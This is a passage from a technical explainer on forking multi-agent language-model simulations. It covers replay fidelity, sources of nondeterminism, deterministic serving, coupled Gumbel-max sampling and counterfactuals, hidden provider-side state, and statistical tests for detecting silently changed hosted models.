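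Agreement in distribution allows each continuation to draw its own random numbers. Individual runs may differ, but each outcome should be as likely from the restored state as from the original. This is enough for a claim about the average effect of the warning. The researcher has to choose an outcome and a margin in advance, such as two percentage points of the final fish stock, then run enough continuations to show that the difference is smaller than the margin. Finding no difference in five runs proves very little, because a sample that small could miss a large difference.

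In the fishery, a researcher could test the environment for exact agreement without calling the model. The program would load the checkpoint from round 150, feed in the parent's recorded catches and messages for rounds 151 to 200, and compare the fish stock after every round. To test the agents' memories, it could build the prompts for round 151 and compare them with those in the parent's log. Agreement in distribution is harder to test because the parent has only one live continuation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also accept a state rebuilt by prefix replay as the reference, and a researcher can run as many continuations from that state as the budget allows.

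Branches that start from the same faulty restored copy can still be compared fairly with each other. Suppose the checkpoint lost the messages that were waiting for delivery. Comparing branches with and without the warning then shows the warning's effect on a society that has lost those messages. Only a comparison with the original run can show whether the result also applies to the society the researcher set out to study.

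Such measurements are rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no agreement rate of the required kind in any of the eight earlier methods they discuss for intervening partway through an agent's run. Shah, whose method is one of the eight, says that the software reports how often replayed actions match the originals, but he gives no figure. Luan and colleagues' perfect score is a measured rate, but it covers only the rebuilt past, not how the run continues from there.

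*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) checks every restore before using it. The software repeats each recorded action in a simulated online shop and confirms that the response is identical byte for byte. It then changes one action and lets the agent continue. This check could miss hidden state that has not yet influenced any response, but the shop is a simple data structure and its tools have no randomness, which leaves little room for such state. Canale and Soulis also restore each run with the agent's original action unchanged and subtract the success rate of these runs from that of the changed runs, so that any effect of restarting cancels out.

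## Why identical branches diverge, and how chance can be held fixed

Suppose the checkpoint from round 150 of the fishery is complete, the restore is exact, and a researcher starts two unchanged branches from it. The first agent to act in round 151 receives an identical prompt in both branches, but its two replies will probably differ.

Identical branches diverge because the software deliberately picks tokens at random and because rounding can make the model's scores vary slightly between identical requests. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can make the random draws repeat. Rounding differences are harder to remove, and they remain even at a temperature of 0.

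### Random draws

At a temperature of 1, the reply that begins "Tomorrow I will catch" continues with "less" 73 percent of the time and otherwise with "more". Two branches that draw independently get different words with probability

$$2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.39$$

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to about 0.21. Most tokens are more predictable than that, but a reply contains many of them. If two draws agree 90 percent of the time at each token, more than half of reply pairs have diverged by the seventh token, since $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$.

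Reusing a seed can give a request the same random draws, but this guarantees the same reply only if the token probabilities are also the same. If they shift slightly, the same draw can select a different token.

### Rounding and batch size

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds very many numbers to produce each score.

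The order varies mainly because of changes in how busy the server is, according to an analysis that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Many programmers had assumed that it varied because graphics chips do thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence. But the operations that produce a reply hardly ever depend on which calculation finishes first, as Willison (2025) reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

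A server processes several requests together in a batch to use the chip efficiently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software divides each long sum into pieces, and so the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores alone and in a batch of eight. Ordinary processors have this problem too.

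At a temperature of 0, a tiny change in the scores can reverse a choice. If "less" scores 0.0005 higher than "more" in one batch and 0.0005 lower in another, the software returns "less" the first time and "more" the second. At a temperature of 1, the same shift would change the probability of "less" by only 0.025 percentage points. Such near-ties are uncommon, but a single one can change the rest of a long reply.

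Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending a model the same request 1,000 times. According to a forum summary of its analysis, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the model gave 80 different replies with ordinary software, but 1,000 identical replies once the company had made the order of the additions independent of the batch.

Batch size still varies on a private server, because the server batches the researcher's own requests together. A hundred branches running side by side produce larger batches than the parent run did. If the branches with a warning run together and the unchanged branches run one at a time, the two groups differ in typical batch size as well as in the warning. The resulting error is probably small, but the researcher can easily avoid it by running the two kinds of branch mixed together.

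### How soon runs part

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how soon runs of the same task diverge for single agents that repair software. They gave 500 tasks to three models, each in two agent programs, and ran every combination ten times at the recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs. For pairs of runs on the same task, they recorded the position of the first token that differed.

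With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two programs, the median position of the first difference was 5 at the default temperature of 1.0 and 56 at a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at the default of 0.6 and 32 at 0. Turning off deliberate randomness therefore delayed the first difference by a sentence or two. Bjarnason and colleagues ran both models on local machines, so neither model shared a server with a company's other customers.

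In one pair of runs at a temperature of 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched one file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. This single chosen example does not show how often an early difference in wording changes the result.

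The overall scores better show whether a temperature of 0 removes most of the chance. If it did, the share of tasks solved should vary less between repeated runs. In the simpler program, with a temperature of 0, the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 percentage points for DeepSWE-preview and rose from 0.7 to 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. With only ten runs per setting, the increase is weak evidence that a temperature of 0 makes results less stable, but there is no sign that it makes them more stable.

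Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agents perform. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its default temperature and 20.4 percent at 0, while another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both. A researcher who uses a temperature of 0 to make a society easier to repeat may therefore be studying agents that behave differently from those at the default temperature.

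Both agent programs kept the whole conversation in the prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues did not test agents whose software shortens or summarises the past, as it does in many simulated societies. In a society, the first difference can come from any agent, and the others may then react to it.

### Deterministic serving in late 2026

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. The company rewrote the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

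These kernels are slower because they don't use the best arrangement for each batch size. According to LMSYS, the first version caused a slowdown of 61.5 percent. LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a widely used open program for running language models, and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35 percent in its own tests. In 50 trials with the same prompt in batches of varying size, the normal mode produced three or four different replies, while the deterministic mode produced one.

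*LLM-42* (2026) describes another drawback on shared servers. If one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which reduced the server's output by 56 percent in one test. This matters less to a researcher whose requests all need repeatable answers, but it helps explain why, according to *LLM-42*, companies use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification and rarely for ordinary service.

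SGLang's deterministic mode is off by default, according to its *Deterministic Inference* page. The other main open program, vLLM, has a batch-invariant mode that was still in beta in November 2026. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page listed only Nvidia's H and B series chips. The current version adds older Nvidia chips and AMD and Intel hardware, and lists several dozen models that the developers have tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

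Batch size is also only one of the things that can change the order of the additions. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four:

- The server processes the same prompt in different batches.
- It reads a long prompt in chunks of different sizes.
- It generates a piece of text token by token, or reads the same text as part of a prompt.
- It reuses stored intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, or computes them again.

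The last two directly affect forking. When an agent reaches round 151 of the parent run, the server may still have the intermediate results it computed when the agent wrote its message in round 149. A branch that starts a week later has to compute them again from the text, so its scores may differ from the parent's even though the prompts are identical.

Qin and colleagues compared the complete set of scores for the next token, bit by bit, under each change. The table gives the number of comparisons that matched when both programs used the same attention kernels, FlashAttention 3:

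| Program and mode | Model | Different batches | Different chunks | Generated or read | Stored or recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, default | Gemma 3 4B | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
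| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

The special modes worked perfectly for Llama and poorly for Gemma 3. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but none from Gemma 3. Even for Llama, the result depended on the kernels. When SGLang's deterministic mode used a different set of kernels, only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated and read text matched. A mismatch means that at least one score differed in at least one digit. The top token will usually still be the same, but a researcher who needs exact agreement over thousands of tokens can't rely on that.

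Vosti is Qin and colleagues' program for running models. It fixes the choice of kernels in advance and reuses stored results only when the preceding tokens are identical. Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state get identical scores and tokens at every position both reach, regardless of what else the server is doing. Their computer-checked proofs show that Vosti meets this definition, given stated assumptions about the compiler and other parts. Its outputs also matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's default mode.

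*CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable shape. Many fast kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape, so the server can keep most of them.

The guarantee in Qin and colleagues' definition holds only for a fixed model, machine and configuration. A checkpoint for exact replay must therefore record the chip type, the serving program's version and the choice of kernels. Before relying on a deterministic mode, a researcher can send some prompts from the parent's log at different times and in different batch sizes, and check that the scores always match.

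### Giving two branches the same luck

With repeatable scores, the researcher can choose whether two branches share their random numbers. Sharing them is useful for measuring the effect of an intervention. Let $Y_1$ be the final fish stock in a branch with a warning and $Y_0$ the final stock in an unchanged branch. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1 - Y_0) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)$$

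If branches from a given checkpoint draw random numbers independently, the covariance between their stocks is zero. If they share the same draws, and good luck raises the stock in both branches while bad luck lowers it in both, the covariance is positive and the difference between them varies less. In older kinds of simulation, sharing draws this way is called the method of common random numbers.

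For language models, researchers usually share the random numbers through the Gumbel-max method. For every token *i* in the vocabulary, the software draws a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise:

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

It then picks the token with the largest value of

$$\ln p_i + g_i$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability. With this particular kind of noise, known as Gumbel noise, each token comes out on top with exactly its own probability $p_i$. The method therefore changes nothing about how often the model produces each token. It does separate the model's probabilities from the luck of the draw, so that the software can use the same luck with different probabilities.

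Suppose an agent in the fishery can either cooperate by catching less or overfish. It cooperates with probability 0.7 in an unchanged branch and 0.8 in a branch with a warning. If the branches draw independently, they disagree when one cooperates and the other does not:

$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$$

Now let both branches use the same noise, $g_C$ for cooperating and $g_O$ for overfishing. With a probability *p* of cooperation, the agent cooperates whenever

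$$g_O - g_C < \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is 0.847 in the unchanged branch and 1.386 in the branch with a warning. If the noise difference is below 0.847, which happens 70 percent of the time, the agent cooperates in both branches. If it is above 1.386, which happens 20 percent of the time, the agent overfishes in both. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, the difference falls between these values and only the warned agent cooperates. For example, noise values of $g_C = 0.2$ and $g_O = 1.3$ give a difference of 1.1.

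Both methods estimate the same average effect, an increase of 10 percentage points in cooperation, but the coupled estimate is more precise. If cooperation counts as 1 and overfishing as 0, the difference within a pair of branches has a variance of 0.37 with independent draws and 0.09 with coupled draws. With 100 pairs, coupling reduces the standard error from about 6 percentage points to 3. Independent branches would need about four times as many pairs to reach the same precision.

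For this one decision, the researcher could read the two probabilities from the model and subtract them. Coupling is useful for outcomes that depend on many later tokens, because the probabilities of those outcomes can't be read directly from the model.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the method by comparing different models on the same questions. For two Llama models of different sizes answering computer science questions, coupling needed 40 percent fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. For sufficiently similar models, the reduction reached 75 percent. When the models were very different, their scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling made no difference.

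A fork compares the same model on different prompts, but the mathematics is similar because it depends only on the two sets of probabilities. Just after a small intervention, the two sets should be close, which favours coupling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that coupling lowers the variance only for certain one-token answers. For longer outcomes, it could raise the variance if the same random draws help one branch and hurt the other, so a researcher should measure the correlation between paired branches.

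Coupling also changes any result that counts which branch of a pair did better. In the fishery example, the warned agent does better than the unwarned one in 24 percent of independent pairs and worse in 14 percent. With coupled draws, the figures are 10 percent and zero. The average effect is the same, but "the warning never made things worse" would be true only of the coupled pairs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that the ranking of several models by such pairwise wins can also depend on whether the draws are coupled.

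Each pair of branches needs its own seed. If a researcher used one seed for all hundred pairs, every pair would have the same random draws, and the researcher couldn't measure how much the effect varies. A researcher can also test the checkpoint and replay by running an unchanged branch with the parent's own random numbers. On a deterministic server, this branch should reproduce the parent exactly. If it doesn't, something is missing from the checkpoint or the replay.

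### What usually follows, and what would have followed in this run

Coupled branches also make it tempting to answer questions about what would have happened in one particular run. An average over many branches shows what would usually follow a warning at round 150. But if an agent overfished in round 151 of the parent run, a researcher may want to know whether that agent would have cooperated in that run had it received the warning.

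Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, describe the difference in Judea Pearl's terms. The question about the average effect concerns an intervention, and the question about the particular run is a counterfactual. To answer the counterfactual, the researcher has to keep the random draws of the original run and change only the warning. The researcher must therefore specify how random draws and probabilities together produce a choice, and different specifications can give different answers.

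Three mechanisms could each make the agent in the fishery cooperate 70 percent of the time without the warning and 80 percent with it.

| Mechanism | Share of overfishing agents that would have cooperated with a warning |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max with the same noise | 33% |
| A fresh draw for each condition | 80% |
| One number *U* between 0 and 1; cooperate if *U* is below 0.7 without the warning, or above 0.2 with it | 100% |

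With Gumbel-max, 30 percent of agents overfish without the warning, and the warning would have changed the behaviour of a third of them, or 10 percent of all agents. Under the last mechanism, every agent that overfishes without the warning has a *U* of at least 0.7, so the warning would have changed the behaviour of all of them. It would also have made some cooperating agents overfish, so the overall cooperation rates are still 70 percent without the warning and 80 percent with it.

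Ordinary branches cannot show which mechanism is right, however many are run, because all three mechanisms predict the same figures, 80 percent with a warning and 70 percent without one.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met this problem when they studied whether a patient might have done better under a different treatment. They give an example with four outcomes:

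| Outcome | Probability before the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One common way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and see where a random number lands. Suppose the result was outcome 2, which means the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, the same number gives outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. The order therefore determines what "would have happened", even though it doesn't affect how often each outcome occurs.

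The switch from outcome 2 to outcome 3 is strange, because the change made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If the original result was *i*, the changed result may be a different outcome *j* only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

where *p* is a probability before the change and *p′* the probability after it. This rules out outcome 3 in the example but allows outcome 4. Gumbel-max satisfies the condition. With only two actions, the condition settles the answer completely, which is why it gives 33 percent in the fishery.

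Stability is a reasonable assumption, but Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, note the objection that its suitability depends on the application. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise by citing its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions.

In a simulation, unlike in a hospital, the researcher can look up how the software samples. If the sampler uses Gumbel-max and the researcher has kept the noise, rerunning the agent with the warning gives the correct answer for that sampler. But another sampler with identical probabilities could give a different answer. The answer therefore depends partly on a programming choice, and the researcher learns little from it about what the agent tends to do.

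The same issue affects chance events in the environment. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile phone network. They could reuse the agent's sampling noise because their own software had produced it, but they had to estimate the network's random conditions from its behaviour in the original run. This brought them closer to the reference result than rerunning everything with fresh randomness, with an average error in data speed of 0.15 compared with 0.28. They obtained the reference by rerunning a detailed network simulator with its original seed, so their test too assumes one noise mechanism. In a simulated fishery, saving the generator position removes the need to estimate the random numbers that control breeding.

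### Why coupling weakens

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a short story about a captain called Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the first after a few tokens. With the original noise, it matched the first story for longer before diverging. Lyra ends up alone after losing her crew and family, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love.

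Chatzi and colleagues also replaced single words in replies to 2,000 questions. In both models they tested, the new text stayed closer to the original on average when they reused the noise than when they drew fresh noise. Coupling therefore delays and reduces differences between texts but does not prevent them.

Part of the problem is alignment, because the noise is tied to positions in the text, with one set of random numbers for the first token, another for the second, and so on. Suppose an unwarned agent writes "I will catch less" and the warned agent writes "I will now catch less". The extra word moves "catch" and "less" one position along, so they are drawn with different random numbers in the two branches, even though both branches use the same list.

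For the same reason, using one seed for a whole simulation is not enough. If all agents draw from one stream of random numbers and the warned agent's reply is 12 tokens longer, every later agent in that branch starts 12 steps further along the stream. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this within a single text by storing the generator's state for each token position. In a society, the researcher can give every request a seed computed from the pair of branches, the agent, the round and the purpose of the call. SGLang supports this by accepting a seed with each request and generating its Gumbel noise from that seed.

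Such seeds keep the noise with the right agent when the turn order changes, but they can't create a match for a message or call that occurs in only one branch. A warning may lead agent 4 to speak before agent 3, so that agent 3 answers a message that is absent from the other branch. Agent 7 may make two calls in one branch and one in the other. As the prompts become less alike, so do the probabilities, and shared noise eventually has no more effect than independent noise. Coupling will therefore probably help more with outcomes soon after the fork than with the state of the fishery 50 rounds later, especially since agents who respond to each other can enlarge small differences.

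Reusing noise is harder when an intervention replaces an agent's model, because the two models may divide text into different tokens. Noise for a token in one vocabulary then has no obvious match in the other. Some common sampling settings, such as those that exclude unlikely tokens, also break the guarantee of counterfactual stability, although Chatzi and colleagues found that reusing noise still kept texts more similar under these settings.

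All of this requires control over the sampler. The researcher has to supply the random numbers, or at least get the model's probabilities for every token and sample from them separately. That is possible with an open model on the researcher's own server. A company that hosts a model may return only finished text, and even if it accepts a seed, it can change its software or hardware without telling its customers. Branches that use such a service generally have to rely on independent draws, which in the two-action example required about four times as many pairs for the same precision.

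## State kept by the model provider

If the agents use a hosted model, a checkpoint can hold every prompt, message and random number on the researcher's own machine and still omit things that affect round 151 of the fishery. The provider may store part of each conversation, hide the model's reasoning, add its own instructions, or replace the model between the parent run and the branches.

The table shows how much control a researcher has over this provider-side state when using OpenAI's API. The first five rows are based on OpenAI's 2026 developer guides. The last row lists things that any provider could change without telling customers.

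| Provider-side state | Save it and copy it into two branches? | Switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Yes, by keeping the text | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, but only in encrypted form | Only on models that can answer without reasoning |
| Compressed history | Yes, but only in encrypted form | Yes, it is optional |
| Prompt cache | No | Yes, on GPT-5.6 and later models |
| OpenAI's hidden instructions | No | No |
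| Safety filters, routing, changes to the model or its software | No | No, and they may show only in the replies |

### Conversations, reasoning and memory

According to OpenAI's guide to conversation state, the agent software can send the whole history with every request or let OpenAI store it. If OpenAI stores it, the software either gives the ID of an earlier response to continue from or attaches a conversation object, a stored list of messages and tool results that grows with use.

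Two branches can continue from the same response ID without affecting each other. But OpenAI keeps responses for only 30 days by default, so a branch started in June could not continue from an ID created in March. Conversation objects do not expire after 30 days, but two branches that attach the same object would add to the same history. Agents in the fishery that were never warned could then read about the warning given in the other branch. The safest approach is to send the whole history with every request, turn storage off, and keep everything the API returns in the checkpoint.

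Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI does not reveal this text but can return it encrypted, for the agent software to send back later. If the checkpoint contains these encrypted items, both branches can start with the same reasoning. OpenAI's server ignores items it classifies as irrelevant, so the researcher can't be sure which ones the model used. If the researcher changes an agent's past in one branch, for example by deleting a promise from its messages, the old reasoning may still refer to the promise, and the researcher can't read the reasoning to check.

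The software should save these items as they arrive. In mid-2025 a developer reported in a forum post, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, that the API would not return the encrypted reasoning of a response already stored on the server. OpenAI may have changed this since. Some newer models also label each reply as a progress update or a final answer. If a restore loses these labels, the model may treat an update as a final answer.

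When a history grows too long, OpenAI's servers can compress it into an encrypted item that carries the important parts forward. OpenAI calls this compaction, and its guide says it happens only if the developer requests it or sets a length at which it should start. A researcher who forks after compaction can give both branches the same item. If the fork comes earlier, each branch produces its own item, and one may keep an agent's promise from round 140 while the other loses it. Nobody outside OpenAI could read the two items to check. The researcher can avoid this problem by using their own software to write summaries in plain text.

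Compression can also remove an agent's tools. Automatic compression keeps the definitions of tools that the developer added partway through a conversation, but on-demand compression does not. If a voting tool was added this way, an agent restored after on-demand compression might be unable to vote until the software supplies the tool again.

A bug at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, affected sessions that users paused and resumed, much as a researcher does with a checkpoint. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, which left the agent forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. This and two other changes that spring affected a library for building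 agents and a third product as well as Claude Code, but not the API. A society built with that library and resumed after a night's pause could therefore have behaved differently from one that ran without a break, even with the same visible messages.

Consumer chat apps can carry facts about a user from one conversation to another, so branches run from the same account might influence each other. OpenAI's API doesn't carry over such facts unless the researcher's software includes them in the request or refers to something stored on the server.

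### Prompt caching

Prompt caching also keeps data between requests, but it doesn't give the model a memory of them. To process a prompt, a model computes intermediate results for every token. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching explains that its servers can keep these results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. The cache holds only what the model would have computed from the prompt anyway. If the researcher deletes a promise from the history, the stored results from that point on no longer match, and the server computes new ones.

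An older OpenAI FAQ, preserved in a copy titled *Prompt caching*, states that replies are identical with and without caching. Caching is meant to work this way, but Qin and colleagues found small rounding differences between stored and recomputed results in other serving software. Cached results last for at least 30 minutes by default on recent models, so a branch that starts later may not be able to reuse its parent's cached results.

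Turning caching off removes this difference but is expensive for forked runs. On most recent OpenAI models, storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal price and each reuse costs 0.1 times. If a hundred branches begin with the same long prompt, the total is at best

$$1.25 + 99 \times 0.1 = 11.15$$

times the price of processing it once, compared with 100 times without caching. A cheaper precaution is to leave caching on and check that treated and unchanged branches reused similar numbers of tokens, which the API reports with each reply.

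### Changes the researcher cannot see

OpenAI places a hidden system message before the developer's text. According to the caching guide, changing the requested amount of reasoning can alter this message. Two branches with different reasoning settings may therefore also have different hidden instructions.

A provider can change such instructions without altering the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. A provider can also replace the model itself. In an example from the same paper, on 29 January 2026 Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, which has about twice as many parameters. The company listed the switch in its public changelog, but a researcher who did not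 read it could have unknowingly continued an old society with a different model.

Safety filters are another possible cause of change. If a provider tightened its filters between March and June, a threat that one agent could send in the parent run might be blocked in a branch. Researchers could detect some of these changes from logs of refusals and error messages, but probably not all.

A fault can also affect only some agents. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three bugs worsened some of Claude's replies between August and early September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The company had identified the causes by 12 September, weeks after the first complaints,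 according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

Suppose ten agents had each made one request per round during that hour. If every request had an independent 16 percent chance of going to the wrong server, at least one agent would have been affected in

$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 83\%$$

of rounds. In fact, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as before. One or two agents might therefore have received worse replies round after round while the others received normal ones, and a researcher could have mistaken this for a lasting difference between the agents.

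### Detecting a changed model

Some services return a fingerprint with each reply, a code that identifies the serving setup. A new fingerprint is a warning that the setup has changed, but not every service provides one, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp received none from the hosted service they tested. The alternative is to send the same test prompts at different times and compare the replies statistically.

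Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two services produce the same distribution of replies. The researcher sends both services the same prompts and measures how similar the replies are, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the services run the same model, replies from different services should be about as similar as replies from one service. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares these similarities:

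$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are replies from one service, *y* and *y′* are replies from the other, *k* is the similarity of two replies, and *E* is an average over many pairs. The result is zero when the distributions are identical. To see how large the result could be by chance, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates it. For a forked society, the two "services" can be the same hosted model in March and in June.

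With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across a range of alterations to the model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each being one model as offered by one provider) for four Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave a different distribution of replies from the weights that Meta had released.

The test is much weaker against subtler substitutions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's detection rate for smaller models with compressed weights stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to the 5 percent rate of false alarms. When a substitute model supplied only a fifth of the replies, the test did no better than chance. It could therefore easily miss a fault like Anthropic's, which affected 16 percent of requests at its worst. Differences in serving software could also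 cause false alarms.

Token probabilities contain more information than the replies themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the logarithm of the probability of each likely token. They repeat this and average the results to smooth out rounding differences. The distance between two sets of measurements is

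$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two sets, and *n* is the number of tokens. They compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Some versions had undergone only a single step of extra training.

| Method | Detection score (AUC) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
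|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking is by far the cheapest of the three methods, but only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned log probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not share details.

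Chauvin and colleagues later found a way to detect small changes to a model from text alone. They search for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of them appears. If each token comes up half the time, three replies to one prompt will all match by chance in a quarter of checks, but this will happen on each of five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

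Sampling three replies to each of five prompts gave an AUC of 0.9 and cost about $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.61. On commercial services, the method flagged changes at eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days, including Together AI's switch to Ministral. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible, and this is a serious limitation for societies that use hosted reasoning models.

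If the weights are public, the researcher can compare a service with a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt. It calculates how probable the replies would be under the claimed model and counts the unusually improbable results. The test adjusts for temperature and for legitimate differences between serving setups, which should reduce false alarms.

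Researchers can also use prompts from the society itself as probes. For example, they might save one prompt from the fishery and collect 100 replies to it in March and another 100 in June. If agents cooperate about 70 percent of the time, this check would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 18 percentage points in the cooperation rate. With 1,000 replies each time, it would have the same chance of detecting a change of 6 points. This probe will miss many small changes to the model, but those it detects will be changes in behaviour that matter to the study.

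### Branches that run months after the parent

Suppose the parent run took place in March and the branches in June. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes happen at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in three months is

$$1 - e^{-0.86 \times 0.25} \approx 19\%$$

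The rate of changes varies widely between providers. At Fireworks it was 2.2 per year, which implies a 42 percent chance of at least one change in three months. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years, but this is still compatible with a three-month chance of up to about 10 percent.

If the researcher compares a warned branch from June with the parent run from March, any difference could be due to the warning, a change in the model, or luck. Comparing it with unchanged branches from June instead rules out a change in the model, but only if the researcher runs them at the same time as the warned ones. Suppose 100 warned branches finish first, the provider then changes the model, and 100 unchanged branches follow. If agents using the new model leave 6 percentage points less of the fish stock, the warning will look 6 points more effective than it was.

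Interleaving the branches prevents this. The researcher runs them in pairs, starting one warned and one unchanged branch together, in random order. If the model changes halfway through, both groups lose an average of 3 points, so the comparison stays fair. The estimated effect is then an average over the two models. Recording the time of every request lets the researcher check whether the warning worked equally well before and after the change.

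Even with interleaving, the June branches show how June's model responds to a warning after reading a history that March's model wrote. The new agents may inherit a quota they would never have agreed to, and a warning might have affected the old agents differently. The researcher can prepare for this by running one group of unchanged branches in March, soon after the parent, and another in June. The difference between the two groups shows how much the provider's changes altered the outcome being studied.

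### Running the model locally

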